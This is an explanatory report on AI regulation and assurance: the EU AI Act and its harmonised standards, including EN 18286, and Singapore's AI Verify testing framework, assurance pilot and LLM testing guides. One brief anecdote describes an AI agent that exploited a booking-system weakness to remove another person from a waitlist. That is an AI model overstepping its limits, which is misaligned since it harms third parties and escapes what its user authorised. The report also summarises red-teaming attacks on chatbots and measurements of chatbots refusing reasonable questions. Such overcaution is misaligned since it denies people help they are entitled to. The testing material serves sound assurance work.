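The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It bans a few practices and puts its most detailed requirements on high-risk systems, which are of two main kinds. Annex I covers AI in products that safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including filtering job applications, so the shortlisting tool is high-risk. The company that sells the tool is its provider, and an employer that uses it is a deployer.

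Articles 9 to 15 set requirements for the system itself, and Article 17 requires the provider to run a quality management system.

| 2019 requirement | Main articles | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | 14 | Kept. People must be able to override or stop the system |
| Technical robustness and safety | 9, 15 | Kept, with added duties on risk management and on declaring accuracy |
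| Privacy and data governance | 10 | Data quality kept; privacy left mainly to data protection law |
| Transparency | 11, 12, 13 | Kept as technical documents, logs and instructions, mostly for deployers and authorities |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 10 | Narrowed mainly to finding and correcting bias in data |
| Societal and environmental well-being | None | Left to voluntary codes of conduct |
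| Accountability | 17 | Turned into management duties, such as assigning responsibilities and reporting serious incidents |

The Act kept most of the guidelines' technical requirements but narrowed most of their social aims. On fairness, for example, the guidelines recommended that teams consult affected people throughout a system's life. Article 10 instead requires the provider to examine its data for biases that could harm people or lead to unlawful discrimination. It doesn't define a fair result, so the shortlisting company still has to choose its own measure of fairness.

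The articles also add requirements that ALTAI lacked. Under Article 9, the provider must set metrics and thresholds in advance and test the system against them. Under Articles 13 and 15, the instructions for use must state how accurate the system is and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. An employer considering the tool in the earlier example might now see both its overall F1 score of 0.82 and its score of 0.79 for one group before buying. The Act does not set a minimum score for either.

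### How the Commission orders a standard

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and leaves the detail to harmonised standards. EU product law has worked this way since 1985. As the European Commission explained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, legislation sets essential requirements and harmonised standards supply the technical details.

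For AI, the drafting falls to CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies. In June 2021 they set up a joint technical committee, JTC 21, whose experts apply through their national bodies. The Commission sent its first request for standards in May 2023, before the AI Act was final, and replaced it two years later. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) lists ten subjects:

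- risk management
- the quality and governance of datasets
- logging
- transparency for users
- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity
- quality management, including monitoring after sale
- conformity assessment

The request also requires the standards to define risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity and, where applicable, to include objectively verifiable criteria and test methods. The committee can base a standard on an international one only if the two are compatible in purpose and approach. It must also involve experts on fundamental rights and data protection. Each harmonised standard needs an annex, known as Annex Z, that matches its clauses to the articles they are meant to satisfy and identifies the relevant requirements the standard doesn't cover.

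European Commission staff attend JTC 21's meetings as observers. Seven had registered when the Commission replied to the Ombudsman, five of them from the unit that supervises the Act's implementation. They comment on legal points but have no vote and don't write the standards. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the level of technical detail, the structure and scope of the standards, and how they fitted together.

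### What presumption of conformity does

A finished standard gives a presumption of conformity only after the European Commission has assessed it and cited it in the Official Journal. The Commission says this presumption "shifts the regulatory burden of proof" to public authorities. If an authority suspected that the shortlisting tool broke a requirement the standard covers, the authority would have to prove it. Without the presumption, the company could have to prove that the tool complied.

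An authority can still disprove the presumption. The presumption also offers no protection against claims under other laws, so a rejected applicant could still sue an employer for discrimination. National governments and the European Parliament can formally object to a cited standard, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

Following a standard is also voluntary. A provider can use its own methods if it can show that they meet the Act's requirements, although a small company may find that harder than following a published standard.

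For most Annex III uses, including hiring, the provider does the conformity assessment itself. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, confirms that biometric systems are currently the only Annex III systems for which outside assessment bodies need a designation. So the shortlisting company could apply a harmonised standard badly, declare that its tool conforms, and start selling it without an outside check.

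Article 41 allows the Commission to adopt its own technical rules, called common specifications, if the standards arrive late or are inadequate, for example because they don't sufficiently address fundamental rights. Following the common specifications also gives a presumption of conformity. A provider that doesn't follow them has to justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

The European Commission told the Ombudsman that it wasn't planning to adopt common specifications, despite its concern about the delays. It said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider if the finished standards failed its assessment.

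### Late standards, then a later law

In September 2024 CEN and CENELEC warned the Commission of significant delays. The new request, dated 23 June 2025, gave them until 31 August, but they missed that deadline too. EN 18286 was the first of the drafts developed in Europe to reach public enquiry, when outsiders can comment through their national bodies. Its enquiry began on 30 October 2025, according to the listing for CEN's *prEN 18286* (2026).

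That same month the two organisations changed their procedure. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, then send them to the working groups "for information and final comments". If a draft did well at public enquiry, CEN and CENELEC would publish it without a formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* calls the measures exceptional and temporary, and gives the fourth quarter of 2026 as the target for making the standards available.

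The shortcut disadvantages anyone outside the small group, because when CEN and CENELEC skip the vote, they hold comments from the enquiry over for the next version. If a disability organisation spotted a serious flaw in a draft, the standard might still be published with that flaw, and gain legal effect if the Commission cited it, while JTC 21 worked on the revision. The enquiry remains open to everyone, and a sufficiently unpopular draft would still fail it, but most national bodies can support a draft that is bad for a particular group.

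Regulation 2026/1744, often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, then moved the Act's deadlines. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for Annex III systems were due to start.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Parliament and Council said the delay was needed mainly because standards and guidance were late and national authorities were being appointed slowly. Without standards, a provider would have had to guess what "appropriate" accuracy meant and might have paid for changes it later had to redo. But job applicants must now wait another 16 months for the Act's protections. The delay may also set an awkward precedent, because companies that must follow the standards help write them and have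 now seen that slow drafting can postpone the law.

If the shortlisting company puts its tool on the market before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same model after that date without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A company that updates its product every month will probably lose this exemption quickly, but it could last for years if the system is left unchanged.

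Two other changes affect the company directly. With 30 employees, it can probably meet the quality management duty in a simplified way, an option the Act originally offered only to firms with fewer than ten employees. The Omnibus also rewrites the rule that lets providers use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias, and extends it to deployers and to systems that aren't high-risk. They can use this data only when other data, including synthetic data, won't work, and they must restrict access to it and delete it afterwards. A company needs to know applicants' ethnicity to calculate shortlisting rates by ethnic group.

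### What EN 18286 requires

EN 18286 went through a formal vote, which closed on 11 June 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) dates the approval to June, while Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, puts the adoption on 12 July. The Commission cited the standard in the Official Journal on 14 October, through Implementing Decision 2026/2274.

The October 2025 draft of EN 18286, reproduced on the sales page for CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), defines quality as a "set of characteristics of an object that fulfils regulatory requirements". This is unusual, because in ordinary quality management a good product is one that meets the needs of customers and other interested parties. A shortlisting tool could satisfy an employer by halving its hiring costs and still be of poor quality under EN 18286 if it breaks the AI Act's rules on data.

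In *EN 18286*, Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026), three specialists at the certifier BSI, divide the clauses into two layers. The draft's table of contents supports this reading, although some provisions have different numbers in the final text.

| Layer | Clauses in the draft | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Managing the organisation | 4 to 7, and 10 | Compliance strategy, responsibilities, planning, staff skills, records, reviews |
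| Managing each AI system | 8 and 9 | Risk, design, testing, data, documentation, suppliers, changes, monitoring after sale, serious incidents |

The shortlisting company would first identify the applicable legal requirements and decide which AI systems its quality management system covers. It would then write a compliance strategy. For each essential requirement, such as human oversight, it can use a cited harmonised standard, a common specification, another standard, its own technical solution, or a combination of these. Management would then assign responsibilities and make sure staff have the necessary skills.

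In the second layer, the company would plan the tool's life cycle, test each version and keep the technical documentation up to date. The draft lists several ways to verify that measures against risks to fundamental rights work, including consulting people who may be affected, testing in real conditions and asking independent experts to review the system. For a hiring tool, the company could, for example, ask disabled applicants to try it and have an employment lawyer examine the results.

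The draft advises the company to judge how serious a harm is by considering how many people it affects, whether it is reversible, and whether it falls on children or others at particular risk. The advice doesn't rely on a numerical score. Wrongly rejecting one applicant who has several other offers may be a small harm, but repeating the mistake for every applicant with a gap in their employment history would be much worse.

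The company has to keep monitoring the tool after launch. Suppose it finds that an update has made the tool reject qualified women more often than qualified men. The draft copies the Act's definition of a serious incident, which includes breaking legal obligations that protect fundamental rights. If the update led to unlawful discrimination, the company might have to report it to the authorities as well as repair the tool.

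### How it differs from ISO/IEC 42001

The Commission considered using ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17 of the AI Act and rejected it. It told the Ombudsman that the standard and the Act use different concepts of risk and that their management systems have different overall objectives. In ISO/IEC 42001, risk is the effect of uncertainty, which can be good or bad and can fall on the organisation itself, as when it loses a contract. In the AI Act and the draft of EN 18286, risk concerns harm, such as damage to a person's health or interference with their rights.

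| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI activities the organisation selects | A defined set of AI systems |
| Controls | The organisation can leave some out, with reasons | Requirements follow the duties in Article 17 |
| Incidents | Optional controls on telling users and others | Reporting under the AI Act |
| Presumption of conformity under the AI Act | No | Yes, for the requirements it covers |

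The difference in scope partly answers the objection that a company can certify one well-run product under ISO/IEC 42001 and leave out a riskier one. A provider could define the scope of its EN 18286 quality management system just as narrowly, but Article 17 applies to every high-risk AI system the provider sells, so it would have to show in some other way that the excluded systems comply.

Naderi and colleagues judge that the organisational clauses overlap heavily with ISO/IEC 42001 and that the clauses about individual systems overlap much less. BSI sells training and certification, so it benefits if clients with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate feel both well prepared and in need of more help. But other evidence supports the main point. The draft has an annex matching its clauses to ISO/IEC 42001, which implies real common ground, and the Commission's rejection of the older standard shows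 that this isn't enough.

BSI overstates the gap in places. Its comparison leaves the ISO/IEC 42001 column blank for reporting serious incidents and for communicating with authorities, but ISO/IEC 42001 does have controls on telling users about incidents and on working out what the organisation must report to outsiders, including regulators. Those controls are optional and don't follow the Act's procedure, so a company would still have work to do, but it might be able to build on them.

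One of the BSI slides, describing BSI's testing service, wrongly states that any provider or deployer of a high-risk system in the EU "will be required to undergo a third-party conformity assessment". Neither the shortlisting company nor the employers that use its tool will need one. Even for AI in regulated products, a high-risk classification doesn't automatically require a third-party assessment, according to Regulation 2026/1744.

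The slides give a more cautious assessment for companies whose AI isn't high-risk. BSI estimates that an auditor could fully assess about 47% of the clauses for such a company and could assess another 37% after reinterpreting them. The remaining 16%, which include the compliance strategy and monitoring after sale, would lose their meaning. The company could still use the standard to organise its work, but a certificate would provide little evidence of "quality" as the standard defines it, because few of the Act's requirements would apply.

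### What EN 18286 leaves to the other standards

Annex ZA of EN 18286 matches the standard's clauses to the requirements of the AI Act. Under the European Commission's standardisation request, a clause that only refers readers to another standard, or works only in combination with one, can't count as covering the legal requirement that the other standard deals with. EN 18286 requires a provider to have a way of meeting the requirements on data, human oversight and accuracy, but it doesn't set out the technical methods. A provider that follows it fully therefore can't presume that its AI system meets Articles 9, 10 and 12 to 15.

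Adam Leon Smith's post *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* says the draft standard is intended to give a presumption of conformity with Article 17, which places a duty on providers. But the request's explanation of the presumption mentions only Articles 9 to 15, which concern AI systems. Before relying on the standard, a company should check both Annex ZA and any restrictions in the decision that cited it.

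JTC 21 is preparing separate standards for the other requirements. All five in this table were still drafts on 21 July 2026, when Naderi and colleagues presented them.

| Subject | Draft | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | 9 |
| Datasets and data governance | prEN 18284 | 10 |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229-1 | 12 to 14 |
| Accuracy and robustness | prEN 18229-2 | 15 |
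| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | 15 |

The draft of EN 18286 relies heavily on the risk management standard, including for its definitions of harm, risk and severity. The risk management standard was still a working draft in October 2025. A sixth text, ISO/IEC 24970 on logging, is an international project that CEN and CENELEC are considering in parallel.

EN 18286 was cited almost a year after its public enquiry began. At the same pace, a draft that entered enquiry in mid-December 2026 would be cited around 2 December 2027, the day the Annex III duties begin. Skipping the formal vote could save some time, but companies need the text well before the deadline so they can redesign and retest their products. The Commission's request also expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission may need to extend or replace it if any drafts are unfinished by then.

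Even the finished standard may not give providers a numerical accuracy target. Under the request, the standard should set out a procedure for providers to select, declare and measure their own accuracy metrics. It should include metrics and "suitably defined levels" for particular kinds of system only where these are justified.

### The dispute over rights and standards

Harmonised standards traditionally dealt with matters such as the strength of a ladder. Under the AI Act, they are also meant to help protect fundamental rights, including privacy and freedom from discrimination. Critics object that private committees will decide what those rights mean in practice, often in meetings closed to the public.

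Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, took this objection to the Ombudsman in 2025. Its complaint relies on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In James Elliott Construction (2016), the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. In Public.Resource.Org (2024), it found an overriding public interest in letting people see them. If standards are law, the group argues, the public should know who writes them. According to the Commission's summary, the complaint asks it to:

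- publish the affiliations of the experts in the committees
- make consultants declare their interests and name their clients
- publish minutes and working documents
- improve the balance of interests, because a few large companies dominate

The present rules are much more closed than that. CEN and CENELEC tell members not to share working documents outside the bodies involved, and their code of conduct limits what participants can reveal about who said what or whom a speaker works for. In an annex to the Commission's reply, CEN and CENELEC said they had done more than usual to inform people about the AI standards, with a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter on inclusiveness that had about 500 subscribers. The public can learn from these how the work is going, but not who argued for a particular clause.

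The European Commission defended the process by arguing that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so the judgment on access doesn't extend to drafts or minutes. It also argued that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. The Commission may be reading the judgment correctly, but its reading gives the public a right to see the text only after the decisions have been made.

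The Commission had earlier refused the group's request for agendas, minutes and affiliations because the department responsible didn't hold them. According to the reply to the Ombudsman, five officials from the unit supervising the Act could open JTC 21's folders on a platform run by others, but the platform showed only which national body had appointed each expert. The Commission therefore has no official record of who employs the members of the committee it monitors.

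It's also unclear how far industry dominates JTC 21. The Commission cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts, which would make industry a minority. But a headcount doesn't measure who has the time to write drafts and attend every meeting, and the "independents" could include the consultants whose clients Corporate Europe Observatory wants to know about.

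The Commission's strongest argument is that engineers who build AI systems know which tests are practical, and that companies will be the main users of the standards. If JTC 21 adopted the conflict-of-interest rules for the Commission's own expert groups, AI companies couldn't take part. That is a good reason not to copy those rules, but it doesn't justify letting an engineer from a large AI company take part without the public knowing who employs them.

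Some civil society groups help develop the standards. The European consumer organisation ANEC has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups, the European Trade Union Confederation leads the group on inclusiveness, and Small Business Standards leads the working group that drafted EN 18286. ANEC has contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, and the announcement of its approval presents the standard as a source of stronger safeguards for consumers against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI. The EU funds much of this participation, giving ANEC about €1.37 million a year for its work on standards of every kind and the trade union confederation €366,000, but the Commission acknowledges that such organisations struggle with the length and cost of the process.

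Better representation wouldn't settle the harder question of how a standard should deal with rights. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it can't interfere in a standard's technical content as long as the text follows EU law and fits the essential requirements. For the shortlisting tool, though, the choice between equal error rates and equal selection rates is both technical and political. If a standard required one of them, a private committee would have decided what fairness means for millions of job applicants. EN 18286 instead leaves the choice to each company. Common specifications would give the decision to the Commission, which answers to the European Parliament but has less technical experience than the industry.

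On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of EU standards for AI more transparent, including how the standards organisations work (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The request came six weeks after the citation of EN 18286, too late to open up the drafting of that standard, but the Commission could still apply it to revisions and to any standards that JTC 21 hasn't finished.

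## Singapore: AI Verify, outside testers and a proposed international standard

Singapore also started with voluntary guidance, but it then focused on developing tests and a market of firms to run them. The government's *Model AI Governance Framework*, first published in 2019, advises companies on matters such as how much human oversight an AI decision needs and how to explain the decision to customers. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024) extended this advice to systems that produce text and images. It covers nine subjects, including data, incident reporting and outside testing.

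An edition for AI agents followed in January 2026 to help organisations use agents responsibly and guard against rogue ones (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*). Agents need separate guidance because they can take actions as well as answer questions. One agent in Australia, asked to book a gym class, found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waitlist. An update in May 2026 added case studies from companies including PwC, Workday and Tencent.

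### How AI Verify makes the aims checkable

AI Verify turns aims like those in the model framework into a checklist and a set of software tests, so that a company can show outsiders that it meets them. Two government agencies, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the Personal Data Protection Commission, launched a trial version on 25 May 2022 and made the toolkit open source on 7 June 2023. They consulted companies such as Google, Microsoft, DBS Bank and Singapore Airlines. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, now runs the project. The version of 29 May 2025 covers generative AI as well as traditional systems, such as models that score loan applications.

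AI Verify has 11 principles, and each one breaks down into outcomes, processes and evidence. The website for the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* counts 106 checks:

| Principle | What it is about | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Telling people about the system and its limits | 15 |
| Explainability | Understanding what drives its decisions | 1 |
| Reproducibility | Tracing and repeating its results | 10 |
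| Safety | Finding and reducing harm | 17 |
| Security | Preventing unauthorised access and tampering | 14 |
| Robustness | Coping with attacks and unexpected inputs | 10 |
| Fairness | Avoiding unintended discrimination | 6 |
| Data governance | Looking after data quality and origins | 4 |
| Accountability | Making someone answer for the system | 14 |
| Human agency and oversight | Keeping people in control | 9 |
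| Inclusive growth, societal and environmental well-being | Benefiting people and the planet | 6 |

These counts appear to leave out checks that apply only to traditional AI. For instance, the full text has 12 reproducibility checks, two of them for traditional AI only. But the full text has 13 transparency checks and the website's count is 15, so a company should record which version it used.

In check 1.1.1, the principle is transparency, and the outcome is that people affected by a system learn about its purpose, limits and risks in a form they can understand. The process is to write an in-house policy on communicating with consumers, and the evidence is that policy. The shop with the refund chatbot would find the document, tick "yes", "no" or "N/A", and add an explanation if necessary. It could tick "yes" for a policy that nobody follows, although for check 1.1.2 it would need evidence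 that it has told people it uses AI.

Check 4.1.1 requires technical tests. The shop would choose benchmarks that suit its chatbot, run them, carry out red teaming and keep the results. The AI Verify Foundation leaves it to people such as the product manager and the risk team to decide whether the scores are acceptable.

### What a summary report shows

AI Verify's software can compile a company's answers into a summary report. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* (2023) uses invented data about a model that predicts whether borrowers will default. It follows an older version of AI Verify with 85 process checks, to which the fictional company answered "yes" 32 times, "no" 29 times and "not applicable" 24 times.

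The summary page also lists all three technical tests as successfully run, which means only that the software finished them. In the robustness test, the model's accuracy fell from 50% to 26% on altered data. In the fairness test, one error rate differed by up to four percentage points between two gender groups, and the report recommends no further action if the company finds the gap acceptable.

The explainability test lists eight factors behind the model's predictions, including gender and race. The advice next to the chart is to consider sharing the factors with stakeholders, or to group them into broader categories if the details are sensitive. It doesn't mention that in many countries a lender that used race to judge applicants would be breaking the law. A careful reader could learn a lot from such a report, but the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) confirms that the toolkit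 sets no pass mark.

### Matching AI Verify to NIST and ISO/IEC 42001

IMDA and NIST published a crosswalk between AI Verify and NIST's main framework in October 2023, and another between AI Verify and NIST's Generative AI Profile in May 2025. In the newer crosswalk, one AI Verify check on accountability, 9.10.1, matches 19 of the profile's suggested actions, so a "yes" to that check doesn't show that a company has done all 19 (NIST, 2025).

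The AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024) matches AI Verify to the controls in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001, but not to clauses 4 to 10, which every certified organisation must meet. A company could use its AI Verify records as evidence for some of the controls, but it would still have to organise internal audits and management reviews. The crosswalk also follows the numbering of an earlier version of AI Verify, and refers to a twelfth section, on organisational considerations, that isn't among the current 11 principles.

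### The Global AI Assurance Pilot

A checklist can't show whether a particular hospital's AI application gives correct answers. In February 2025, IMDA and the foundation launched a pilot to learn how to test such applications, and most of the work took place between March and May. The pilot had five ground rules:

- The application had to use a large language model (LLM) or a model that also handles images, sound or video.
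- It had to be in use or intended for use, and not just an experiment.
- The work had to be technical testing, not a check of company procedures.
- The testers had to examine the whole application, not only the model inside it.
- An outside organisation had to do the testing.

The pilot brought together 17 organisations that deploy AI and 16 specialist testing firms, from Singapore and eight other places. Sixteen of the 17 applications were in use, although seven of those were in beta or open only to selected users. Twelve applications served an organisation's own staff, and 12 had a person involved in the workflow.

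Each deployer chose the risks that mattered most to it. The most common was inaccurate or incomplete output, chosen for 15 applications. Unsafe content and breaches of rules specific to the use were chosen for nine each, and unfair bias and damage to reputation for five each. MIND Interview, which sells a tool for screening job candidates, chose unfair bias. Its tester measured impact ratios by sex, by race and by the two combined. The shortlisting tool described earlier had the same kind of ratio, at 0.69.

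The testers also had to decide who or what would score the answers. Most applications had more than one kind of evaluator:

| Evaluator | Applications | How it might score the shop's refund chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Another LLM, acting as a judge | 14 | It compares each answer with the refund policy |
| People | 13 | Refund staff read a sample of answers |
| Fixed rules | 10 | A script checks the refund amount against the order |
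| Smaller models | 4 | A simple classifier flags abusive language |

These counts come from the text of the AI Verify Foundation's main report. Its detailed table gives slightly different totals, 14 for people and 13 for LLM judges.

### A hospital and an airport

Changi General Hospital's application extracts key facts from patients' medical reports and recommends follow-up care based on clinical guidelines. The testing firm, Softserve, first compared the application's final output with a medical expert's answer, then added two tests of the steps in between. One compared the extracted facts with the correct facts. The other put the facts through the guideline's decision tree, a fixed series of questions that leads to a recommendation, to find out what the application should have recommended.

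The extra tests help show which step caused a mistake. If a report records three polyps but the application extracts two, its recommendation may be wrong even though it applied the guideline properly, and the team would need to fix the extraction. If the extracted facts are right but the recommendation doesn't match the decision tree, the fault lies in a later step. Ordinary scripts could make both comparisons, so the tests didn't depend on another LLM's judgement. The hospital's historical records needed new labels before they could be used for testing.

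PRISM Eval and Guardrails AI tested Changi Airport's chatbot, which answers travellers' questions. PRISM Eval attacked it with thousands of prompts designed to draw out six kinds of unsafe content. Guardrails AI invented typical users with help from the airport's business staff, then had an LLM write large numbers of questions those users might ask. The company was looking for false statements, toxic content and refusals to answer reasonable questions.

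The airport measured the percentage of refused requests that the chatbot should have answered. In a hypothetical case where it refused 200 requests and 30 were reasonable, the false refusal rate would be 15%. But if travellers had asked 3,000 reasonable questions in total, the chatbot would have refused only 1% of them. A buyer should therefore ask which total any refusal rate is based on.

### How many prompts are enough?

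Most of the pilot's testers used a few hundred test cases, because choosing the tests had taken up much of the time. Many projects took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks. A few hundred cases can reveal common failures but will probably miss rare ones. If a chatbot fails once in every 1,000 prompts, a test with 300 prompts has about a 26% chance of catching a failure.

In a guest article in the main report, Guardrails AI's co-founder Safeer Mohiuddin mainly argued that sending prompts at random is impractical and that testers should aim for the situations where failures are likely. Mohiuddin wrote that catching a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence takes about 10,000 prompts for each type of risk. It actually takes about 92,000 if each prompt has an independent 0.01% chance of failing, which strengthens the argument. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing at least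 one failure is 63%.

### What the pilot concluded

Based on the pilot, the foundation recommended that deployers choose which risks to test to fit the application and expect to create much of their test data themselves, since 13 of the 17 projects had trouble finding it. It also recommended testing intermediate steps where possible, and using LLM judges only with careful design and human checks.

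A test of a road safety chatbot supports the advice about intermediate steps. The tester, a firm called Verify AI, could see only the chatbot's final answers. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Verify AI* (2025), the firm found it hard to work out why the chatbot had invented something because it couldn't tell which documents the chatbot had retrieved.

Participants also wanted a scheme for accrediting testers, and common standards so that two firms testing the same system would reach the same result. Singapore has since worked on both.

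It also made the pilot permanent as the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which opened on 7 July 2025 and pairs deployers with testers for up to three months. By May 2026, the sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 industries and 12 places, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026). That total probably includes the pilot's 17, because the latest group had 13. The newer applications included a hiring agent, a chatbot that gives children emotional support, and one that answers junior doctors' questions about treatment and doses.

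### From the pilot to ISO/IEC 42119-8

Singapore's proposed standard for testing generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8, draws on AI Verify, the foundation's sandbox and IMDA's Starter Kit, a guide to testing LLM applications. IMDA and Enterprise Singapore announced it on 20 April 2026, but the project had begun the year before. Serbia's standards body, ISS, lists the proposal ballot as closing on 10 June 2025 in *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8* (2025), and Germany's standards body dates the project from that September.

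The document would cover systems that take text and produce text, such as chatbots and summarisers. Testers currently use the same words for different work. "Red teaming", for example, might mean an afternoon of improvised questions at one firm and a month of automated attacks at another. The document would define the terms and set requirements for planning tests, interpreting the results and recording what the testers did. It would also explain how red teaming and benchmarking complement each other. MLCommons, which is contributing to the work, says one aim is to settle what makes a benchmark useful.

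According to BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, the proposed standard would cover attacks through prompts but not others, such as planting bad examples in a model's training data. It also would not set technical quantities, such as a minimum number of prompts. A firm that used 300 prompts and one that used 92,000 might both comply with it, though they would have very different chances of finding a rare failure. As with NIST's framework, this flexibility lets testers adapt to uses with different risks. But the standard would make results easier to compare only if testers also had to disclose how many prompts they used and how they chose them.

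ISO lists ISO/IEC 42119-8 at stage 20.00, which means the committee has approved and registered the project, and says a working group has prepared a draft. It will be a technical specification, which ISO uses when a subject is still developing, rather than a full international standard. Nobody can claim to have tested a system to it until it is published.

### Accrediting the testers

A hospital that wants an outside test also has to choose a tester and may not know how to judge one. Singapore announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme in May 2026 because there was no clear definition of a qualified AI testing firm, according to the country's economic development agency (EDB, 2026).

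The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* requires applicants to prove that they can perform the specific tests they offer, which the foundation checks against guidelines such as the Starter Kit. They also need a relevant track record, sound finances, enough staff and systems to do the work, and a commitment to do business in Singapore. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months, after which a firm must apply again.

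On 14 October 2026, IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, named the first five firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. All five had taken part in the 2025 pilot and together tested nine of its 17 applications. Ng said accreditation recognises particular skills and doesn't mean a firm can test every kind of AI system, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026). A hospital should therefore check that the firm's accreditation covers the risks the hospital is worried about.

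Accreditation also doesn't guarantee that an application is safe. The tester examines an agreed list of risks at one point in time. If the hospital later switches to a new model or connects the application to another company's software, the earlier results may no longer apply. The hospital is still responsible for deciding whether to accept the remaining risks.

The programme also does not show that two accredited firms would reach the same result, as participants in the pilot wanted. The foundation could check this by giving several firms the same application, with known faults, and comparing their reports. This would test competence better than reviewing each firm's past work.

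### Volunteers, promoters and missing results

Everyone in the pilot and sandbox volunteered, and the deployers chose which risks to test. Companies confident in their products are more likely to volunteer, so the applications tested may be better than average, and a company with a dangerous product can avoid testing altogether. But testers learned from working systems in hospitals, banks and an airport, and Singapore might have struggled to get that access if deployers had feared punishment for what the testers found.

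The organisers also have an interest in the programme's success. IMDA's job includes developing Singapore's digital economy, and the foundation wants the market for AI testing to grow. The foundation offers accredited firms introductions to customers, and the requirement to do business in Singapore is unrelated to how well a firm tests. It helps a little that the foundation charges no fees, so it doesn't earn money from each firm it approves. But the same organisation writes the testing framework, runs the sandbox, accredits the firms and promotes them. A separate accreditation body would have less reason to approve a weak applicant.

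The biggest gap is in public information about test results. IMDA and the foundation chose not to see the pilot's results, and sandbox results stay between the deployer and the tester unless they agree to share them (AI Verify Foundation, *Global AI Assurance Sandbox*, 2025). Confidentiality probably encourages companies to look for embarrassing faults, but it also prevents the public from learning how many applications failed, whether anyone fixed them, or whether users were better off afterwards.

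The World Privacy Forum's *Risky Analysis*, a study of AI governance tools in several regions, warns that these tools can create false confidence unless someone evaluates them. Singapore could do this without naming any company. Changi General Hospital, for example, could count the wrong recommendations in a sample of cases before and after the fixes that followed a test, and the foundation could publish combined figures for all participants.

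## How an AI application is tested, step by step: Singapore's testing guides

Singapore publishes its guidance on testing AI applications, so a company can run the tests itself or check what a testing firm is offering. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, released in January 2026, is a voluntary guide to testing applications that produce text, such as chatbots and summarisers. It draws on the assurance pilot and on comments from more than 60 companies. An earlier version, described in the AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing*, covered four risks, and the January version adds a fifth, bias in decision making.

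The kit is for testing a whole application, not just the language model inside it. An application usually also has parts such as a search through company documents and filters that block some requests. The AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* points out that these extra parts create more points of failure. A model that did well in its developer's tests can still misstate the shop's refund policy if the application gives it the wrong document.

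The procedure has three steps, which a team completes before launch and repeats when the application changes:

1. Identify the relevant risks and set a threshold for each.
2. Test the application's outputs, then its components.
3. Assess the results and decide whether to launch, or to fix something and retest.

### Choosing the risks

The five risks are false statements, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leaks and vulnerability to attack. A team chooses which to test for by listing the ways people will use the application, then working out which risks apply to each use and how much harm a failure could do.

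IMDA gives the example of a chatbot that helps medical staff summarise patients' histories and decide how urgently to treat them. False statements matter for both uses, because the chatbot could leave out a condition or invent one. Bias matters for deciding urgency, because the chatbot could recommend less care for some groups. IMDA considers leaks less of a concern because the chatbot is internal. This may underestimate the risk in a hospital, where many employees have no right to see a given patient's records, but IMDA does recommend a small test even for risks that seem minor.

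An application is more likely to fail if it accepts any question a user types, or produces so much output that nobody can review it properly. Fine-tuning a model, which means training it further for a particular purpose, can weaken its safeguards. Failures are more serious if they affect children or other vulnerable people, or if the application can pass its mistakes on to other systems.

CREX, a startup whose software estimates hotels' carbon emissions from invoices and electricity bills, went through this exercise with help from IMDA and Deloitte. It gave priority to the risk of wrong emissions figures. It also decided to test whether someone could manipulate the software into reporting zero emissions and whether the software might reveal clients' data.

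### Why there is no universal pass mark

Like NIST, IMDA sets no universal pass mark, because the acceptable level of risk depends on the use. Each organisation sets its own thresholds, and the kit offers several ways to set them.

For severe or irreversible harms, such as producing material that sexually exploits children, the threshold should be zero failures. If the application fails even once, the team must fix the problem and test again. An application that passes every test could still fail later.

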